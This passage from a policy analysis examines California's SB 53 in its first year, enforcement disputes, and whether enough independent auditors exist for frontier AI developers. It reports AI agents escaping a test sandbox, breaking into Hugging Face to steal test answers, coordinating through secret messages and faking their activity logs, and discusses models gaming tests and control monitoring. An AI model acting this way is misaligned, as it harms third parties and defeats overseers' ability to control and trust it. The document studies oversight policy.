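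The effect of comparing frameworks depends on whether anyone acts on the results. Companies had been publishing these frameworks since 2024 or earlier, and their scores were still low at the end of 2025, though the practice was new and the benchmark demanding. Comparison also shows only what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to assess compliance, partly because there are no standardised external audits. A reader could rank Brackwater's framework above every other company's without learning that Brackwater had skipped the test.

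There is a good argument for letting companies write their own commitments. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed, and they value SB 53 for producing evidence in the meantime. These points support leaving thresholds and test methods out of the statute. They are weaker arguments against requiring an auditor, because the audit clause that lawmakers removed from SB 53 would have checked each company only against its own plan.

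## What has SB 53's first year shown about transparency without audits?

In its first year, SB 53 gave outsiders enough published material to accuse a developer of breaking its own promises, but not enough to establish whether it had. In the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. California officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report it to them. The public learned about that attack and several similar ones mainly because companies chose to disclose them.

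### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety framework.

The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought it might help someone do significant damage by hacking. For models in that category, the framework requires extra safeguards in case the model misbehaves, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

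OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked the ability.

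The Midas Project found this possible breach by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it published about the release, without relying on a leak or whistleblower. SB 53's supporters hoped the law would work this way.

Only OpenAI has the evidence needed to go further. The company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold, or whether staff interpreted the framework this way before or after they knew the model would count as high-risk. An auditor could have checked the company's records. The audit clause that lawmakers removed from SB 53 would also have required the auditor to report any part of a developer's framework that was too unclear to check, and OpenAI itself called this part of its framework ambiguous. But those audits would not have started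 until 2030, so keeping the clause would not have helped here.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the state examined the complaint and found nothing or never examined it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

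Outsiders have also used published commitments to notice when companies retreat from them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly grades nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows a large developer to make such changes if it publishes them with a justification. Some of these changes may have been made before the law took effect.

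### What happened in the summer of 2026

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models ran as agents, systems that use software tools to complete a task with little human direction. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

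About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, Pho reported for Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

The facts came out over four months. Fortune (2026) reported what OpenAI's staff revealed at a security conference in August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* covered Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures.

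| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had carried out the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Days later | Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken out | Anthropic and Meta |
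| Early August | OpenAI's agents had worked together through message boards | OpenAI staff |
| Late August | The agents had faked parts of their activity logs | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had let in |
| September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The Attorney General |

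### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel the agency has set up for companies to submit incident reports. But on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the Assembly's privacy committee that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

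The legal answer is less clear than Snow suggested. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared what was known in July with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a death, so they did not apply. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions:

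- **Deception to get around controls or monitoring.** The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **No evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this condition.
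- **A materially higher catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small and a long way from the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses in the statute. An agent that can hack on its own could do more harm, but so could a model that improves in most other ways.

The law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception itself. KQED's article overstates this exclusion when it describes it as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

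The argument for a duty to report became stronger after Snow spoke. More than two weeks after the hearing, METR published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their own logs, which is good evidence of deception. The question of catastrophic risk remains open. SB 53's definition includes cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had just committed one, but a court could reasonably find that an attack to get test answers is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster costing more than $1 billion.

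Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often can't tell whether these conditions are met until someone has investigated whether the model deceived it and how much the risk has grown. They argue that a reporting law exists to bring out that information, so it makes little sense to require developers to have it before they must report.

The reporting duty also depends on the developer noticing the incident, because the 15-day deadline starts only on discovery. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An outside examiner who tested the company's monitoring might find gaps in it earlier, though an annual visit could easily come too late.

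If OpenAI had filed a report, the public would probably not have seen it. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from California's public records law. The state may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. Starting in 2027, OES must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year. For now, nobody outside government can say how many reports companies have filed, if any.

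Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because it gave the state several ways to trigger a report. He is probably right that the case for reporting would have been easier to make, since SB 1047's reporting requirement did not depend on deception. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the attack had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and might have decided that it had not.

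### What voluntary disclosure left out

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that the public knows much of what it does about these incidents only because companies reported them voluntarily, and that public accountability can't depend on companies' willingness to share information. She wrote this in support of her own bill to strengthen SB 53, but the order in which the facts became public largely supports her account. There were three exceptions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion as its victim, Reuters uncovered the German case, and the Attorney General obtained the largest number by investigating.

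OpenAI also limited its cooperation with outside reviewers. It let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the incident, and they produced some of the most important details. But OpenAI confined them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. Calvin thought the reviewers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures, and thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

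That fairly describes what a company can get from a review it controls. OpenAI could have refused any review, so the public is better off for this one. But a compliance auditor would have asked the excluded questions and had a legal right to the records.

Voluntary disclosure also puts pressure on the wrong companies because, as Arnold and Llerena note, a company that volunteers information will face more scrutiny than one that doesn't. In July, KQED could name only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly admitted containment failures, and it warned that silence from the others did not mean nothing had happened. Meta's disclosure soon confirmed this. After seeing what happened to OpenAI in the autumn, a general counsel might well advise disclosing less next time.

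### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quoted him as saying his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

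California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant monitoring, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had left more than 50 of them undisclosed to the public.

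These are one side's allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quoted OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

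Breaking one's own safety policies and misleading the public about them are close to what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's caption cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, probably for several reasons. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53's penalty clause mentions only monetary penalties. An internal policy may also fall outside the published framework that SB 53 makes binding. And California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so Bonta can use it without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident.

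The older law's penalties are lower, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation.

Officials elsewhere have also relied on general laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which fifteen states cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show the tests were safe.

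### Does disclosure catch only flagrant breaches?

In November 2025, ARI expected the state to depend on press reports, tips and its own suspicions, and warned that without third-party verification SB 53 risked "being enforced only in fairly egregious cases". It noted that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with audit requirements for this reason.

Enforcement so far fits the prediction well. Bonta announced his investigation after hundreds of agents had attacked another company and the victim had gone public, which is about as egregious as a case without injuries can be. The quieter dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex led to no announcement in February. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bonta's office may have pursued that dispute privately and one year is a short time for a new law.

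ARI was less accurate about detection. It did not list watchdogs who compare a company's published documents, which is how the Midas Project found an alleged breach that was technical rather than flagrant. This method works only when outsiders can see both the promise and the conduct. It would not have exposed the weak monitoring in OpenAI's internal tests, because nobody outside the company could see them.

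Even the state's lawmakers have struggled to tell whether companies are obeying the law. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the subject, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If she couldn't tell after seven months, an ordinary reader of the published frameworks has little chance, though her remark doesn't mean that companies are breaking the law.

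ARI also warned that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has identified, and gives the state no emergency powers. This looks more serious after the summer, when, according to Fortune, OpenAI paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The pause was OpenAI's own decision, and OES could not have used SB 53 to stop the work if the company had continued.

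An audit would not have solved all of this. An auditor working under SB 1047 might not have finished the first audit by July, and a report of violations would not have stopped a test. Calvin made a more modest and more plausible claim when he told Mission Local that, with SB 1047 in force, the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models.

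### Did the law produce evidence for later rules?

Supporters can reply that SB 53 was meant as a first step. When it passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that other governments could learn from its "evidence-generating transparency measures" when writing their own AI rules. On this view, a first law succeeds if legislators learn from it what the next one should contain.

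California's policy changed quickly. On 18 September, the Governor asked two agencies to recommend changes to state law by 16 November (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). He wanted proposals for external safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the companies' frameworks, a way to shut models down in an emergency, and a duty to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents. Some of these measures had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, also called for a stronger SB 53.

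However, the evidence behind this change came mostly from outside SB 53. Hugging Face would presumably have announced its breach under any law. OpenAI disclosed its part without a legal duty to, and Bonta obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents through an investigation. SB 53 may have made companies more open, because a developer that expects to have to explain itself to the state has less to gain from silence, but none of the companies has given that as its reason.

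SB 53's clearest contribution was to show where the law falls short. Because California had defined a reportable incident, legislators could ask OES in public whether a real attack met the definition, and the answer showed them what to fix. Without SB 53, the argument over what to report would have stayed hypothetical. But this useful evidence emerged only after an attack on another company, and Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests that a careful reader could have spotted the problem in the statute beforehand.

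The attack didn't settle the political disagreement over SB 1047 either. Representative Lofgren, who had asked in 2024 for rules that guard against demonstrable risks, told Mission Local afterward that she did not regret opposing the bill. Representative Ro Khanna also had no regrets and said the federal government was better placed to regulate the kind of training he blamed for the incident.

### How the state could check companies' claims

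In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's design but consider it unfinished. They regard the incidents as proof that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, and they expect more as models improve. They call for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very fast. They think much depends on early choices about which companies the rules cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort through incident information.

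The report's writers know the subject well but are not detached from it. Cuéllar helped lead the Working Group that first proposed "trust but verify", and he has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at OES, and one of the advisers is now at OpenAI. People who helped design the approach are therefore among those judging it. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and several of them would mean more work for these three employers.

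Their description of SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims is hard to reconcile with the past year. OES receives only what companies send it. Bonta had to open an investigation and issue subpoenas, and by his account he still could not get a full list of incidents. The state's general investigative powers did help it learn more than the public had, but they are slow, and a company with good lawyers can resist them.

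Arnold and Llerena propose, more specifically, that companies report any event likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability in hacking or biology, or a security failure. The theft of a model or a loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. A state agency could adjust the list by regulation. It could also investigate after a serious event, because SB 53's "short and plain statement" leaves out most of what officials would want to know. In July, they would have wanted to know how strong the sandbox was, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

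They also want to keep the burden on companies low. Most reports could arrive at regular intervals, a company still dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first, and officials could combine and anonymise the results to protect companies. One of their warnings applies to the summaries of internal-use risks that SB 53 requires. The law sets no minimum for the assessments behind them, so a company that looks less carefully for risks has less to report.

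Arnold and Llerena doubt that government staff will be enough for the fact-finding. They expect states to need some help from third-party auditors, who they think would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

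## Are there enough qualified auditors, and could they do the job?

There are probably enough qualified people to check once a year whether each large frontier developer followed its own safety framework, but not enough to rerun the developers' safety tests as well. The bigger obstacles are that developers still decide how much outsiders may see, nobody has settled how to measure some of the worst risks, and many experienced evaluators have close ties to the companies.

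Demand for auditors rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. A CalMatters report of 6 October, republished as Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), described policymakers turning to "a new class of professionals" to address the dangers of AI. It also named two problems with relying on them, conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a technology that people can use for almost anything. Californians seem to support such evaluation. In a Carnegie Endowment survey that spring, about three in four said the government should require testing of advanced models.

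### Who could do the work

Most of the experienced organisations are nonprofits that test models. Their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, has only twelve members, as its critic Bak-Coleman noted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that outside assessments focused on what models can do and included little about how companies govern risk. They concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist.

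METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the think tank that led the work of Brundage and colleagues, sought $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune (2026). At AVERI's budget per employee, METR's new money would pay for about 150 person-years of work. But METR plans to spend it on research and incident investigations as well as risk assessments, and AVERI does not intend to sell audits.

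Larger firms could supply more people. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, told Fortune that accounting and testing firms might move into AI safety, or that startups might take on the work. The consulting firm Accenture has since begun evaluating Anthropic. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Its head of AI told her that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. Such firms know how to examine a company's records, but they would have to hire or train people who can judge whether a test of a model was any good.

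Most people with that skill work for AI companies or used to. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the job. An auditing firm therefore has to compete for staff with some of the best-funded employers in the world, and the people it hires may have former colleagues at the companies they audit.

### Access to models and records

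According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access to a model as a paying customer. They could send it questions and read the answers. Companies rarely let them examine a model's internal workings or the safeguards around it.

One of the few exceptions was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered written questions, and let it interview key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits in the field. An auditor would need the same kinds of evidence to check a company's compliance with its framework.

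Access improved after the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so they could not have caught it. Some of the gravest risks come from companies' internal use of their models, and many depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also detect a test and behave differently during it.

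By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team had six members, and Anthropic could not veto what they published, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of organisations but reached the same conclusion about access.

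Two of those organisations published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers a project on whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a nonprofit research lab's review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks with employee-like access | The company cannot veto publication |
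| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months assess whether models subvert controls | OpenAI may ask for redactions; facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run in the first phase |
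| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because the incidents of the summer happened during internal testing. Transluce may give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them, but the public and the state won't. But Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

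None of these arrangements is a compliance audit. Brackwater, the invented developer, released a model without the promised biology test. An evaluator who had spent those months studying Brackwater's alignment tests might never have asked for the biologists' records, and Brackwater could have refused such a request. The audit clause that lawmakers removed from SB 53 would have given the auditor a legal right to the records, which more money or training cannot provide.

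### What would an auditor measure against?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science is not yet good enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

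This is a strong objection to asking an auditor whether a model is safe, and it also weakens the case for having auditors rerun a developer's tests. If a model has learned to behave well whenever it recognises a test, an auditor who repeats the test will get the same misleadingly good score. The objection matters much less when an auditor is checking whether Brackwater tested the final version before release, because that check relies on dates and accurate logs.

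Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes making the harder questions more like the easier ones by having developers state specific safety claims that evaluators then try to confirm or refute. In Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, the claims include that training gave models no incentive to subvert controls and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear example would refute the second claim. Confirming it is much harder, because the evaluator would have to trust that the company's monitoring would have caught an attempt.

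Auditors should therefore say how confident they are, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A higher level means that the auditor took less on trust, not that the company is safer.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
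| AAL-2 | Findings about the company's risks as a whole, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Findings across the full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Findings strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

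The audit in SB 1047 would have needed something like AAL-2, because the auditor had to assess internal controls and compliance across the company. Its first audit year would have begun in the same month that Brundage and colleagues described AAL-2 as a goal. Even a good AAL-2 audit could miss deliberate deception by the company, and many readers of the audit would not know this. Brundage and colleagues point to the same misunderstanding in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less.

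An annual report can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or the software around it can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose keeping in-depth periodic checks for matters that change slowly, such as governance, and adding a review after each major release or serious incident. Findings about a model would expire when the facts behind them changed.

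The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for the relationship between an evaluator and a developer. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters. The standard covers matters such as independence and disclosure, so it could help readers judge how freely an evaluator worked, but it does not specify how many biologists should grade a test or what score should cause concern.

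### Secrets and security clearance

An auditor with full access would hold material that criminals and foreign governments want, and evaluators have already attracted attackers. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator holding unreleased models or a developer's unredacted security plan would be a much more valuable target.

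Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive files to only a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For files too sensitive to share, they suggest that software could analyse them and report only its conclusions. The first method is ordinary practice in other industries. The second works only if auditors can trust the software, which is itself a research problem.

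Much of what matters about nuclear weapons is classified, so a private auditor without federal clearance could not judge whether a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge included the right questions. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has helped Anthropic with such tests for this reason. Defence contractors employ people with clearance, but most evaluators are small research groups not set up for classified work. Neither SB 1047 nor the audit clause in SB 53 mentioned clearance. An uncleared auditor could still check whether a test took place, who ran it, and whether managers waited for the result.

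### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

The developer would have chosen and paid its auditor under both California bills. Financial auditing works the same way and has had well-known failures. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI auditor would be in a worse position, since there may be only eight or ten potential clients in the world.

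Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides office space.

An evaluator that refuses payment still has a reason to be tactful if its reputation and research depend on seeing unreleased models. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters what evaluators had said to her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Neither higher fees nor a ban on fees would remove that incentive. A legal right of access might, because the company could no longer punish an unwelcome report by denying future access.

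In September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, control over their own reports, and funding that would continue even after an unflattering finding. It said that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and that the company should be able to redact only a short list of sensitive matters, for a limited time. It had more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and CalMatters counted more than 200 by October.

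Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed that letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot with less access and broader redactions, which may cover any "non-public information". It was probably right to accept, since it would otherwise have learned nothing, and it has been open about the compromise. Still, the episode suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power while access is voluntary.

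Personal ties are harder to regulate. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

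The Forum's own standard may not catch such ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1 misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't clearly bar a competitor from controlling it. Evaluators' donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman opposes the whole arrangement, and he overstates how strongly a shared funder or a former employer indicates capture. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked their logs, which was unfavourable to OpenAI. Still, a rule on pending job offers would be easy to write, and it would be hard to argue against one.

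Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The cooling-off periods would temporarily exclude the former lab employees who know best where a company might hide a problem. California would have to choose between a larger pool of auditors and a more independent one, at least for the first few years.

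### An estimate of the staff needed

Nobody has published a count of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Those below are simple so that readers who disagree with them can replace them.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | 8 | Assumption. The state publishes no list. The Future of Life Institute grades nine leading AI companies, and not all of them need meet California's thresholds. |
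| One compliance audit | 24 person-months | Assumption, equal to Apollo's OpenAI pilot: six people for four months |
| Rerunning the main evaluations once | 72 more person-months | Assumption: one further project of that size each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Working time per auditor | 9 months a year | Assumption, allowing for leave, training and gaps between audits |
| Staff available | 60 full-time | Assumption: ten suitable people at each of the Forum's twelve members, giving half their time |
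| Cost | About $39,000 per person-month | AVERI's budget: $13 million for 14 staff over two years |

The number of auditors needed is the number of developers times the person-months per audit, divided by nine. For a compliance audit alone, eight developers at 24 person-months each would require about 21 auditors (8 × 24 ÷ 9).

| Annual work for each developer | Total person-months | Auditors needed | Cost per developer |
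|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | 192 | 21 | $0.9 million |
| Compliance audit and one rerun of the evaluations | 768 | 85 | $3.7 million |
| Compliance audit and two reruns, for two major releases | 1,344 | 149 | $6.5 million |

Sixty people would be enough for the compliance audits but not for the full reruns. The first result is fairly robust, because 60 people would still be enough if each compliance audit took almost three times as long as assumed. Even with twelve developers and 36 person-months per audit, the work would need 48 people. The supply estimate is the weakest input. Counting only METR's six people at Anthropic and Apollo's six at OpenAI would give 12, too few even for the compliance audits. That count is very cautious, though, because it leaves out the rest of METR and Apollo and everyone at the other organisations.

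If strict independence rules excluded half of the available staff, the remaining 30 could still do the compliance audits. They could not also rerun the evaluations in even one of the three risk areas, because the two tasks together would take about 43 people.

The shortage is mainly of AI specialists. If they did a third of the work on each compliance audit, eight audits would need only about seven of them full-time, and accounting or consulting firms could provide the rest of the staff. Reruns would need a far higher share of specialists.

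AI might reduce the labour, particularly for reruns, which are largely software work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can. But the most capable tools come from the companies under audit, so an auditor would have to be careful about using a developer's model to assess the honesty of that developer's models.

The cost looks manageable for a large company. A $0.9 million audit is less than 0.2% of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, and less than 1% of the $100 million minimum that SB 1047 set for spending on training a model. These figures exclude computing costs and the developer's staff time. They also assume that a commercial auditor would charge about what a think tank spends, and it might charge much more. Even so, Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the burden on startups seems weak for a compliance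 audit. It would be stronger if the law required several reruns a year from a company with little revenue.

### The European Union's answer to a shortage

The European Union already asks developers to use outside evaluators and has an explicit rule for when they can't find any. Both are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

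Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must have subject expertise and experience evaluating models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model for further research. Signatories promise not to take legal action against people who test the model in good faith under the agreed rules.

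The Code excuses a company from outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. A company that relies on this second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

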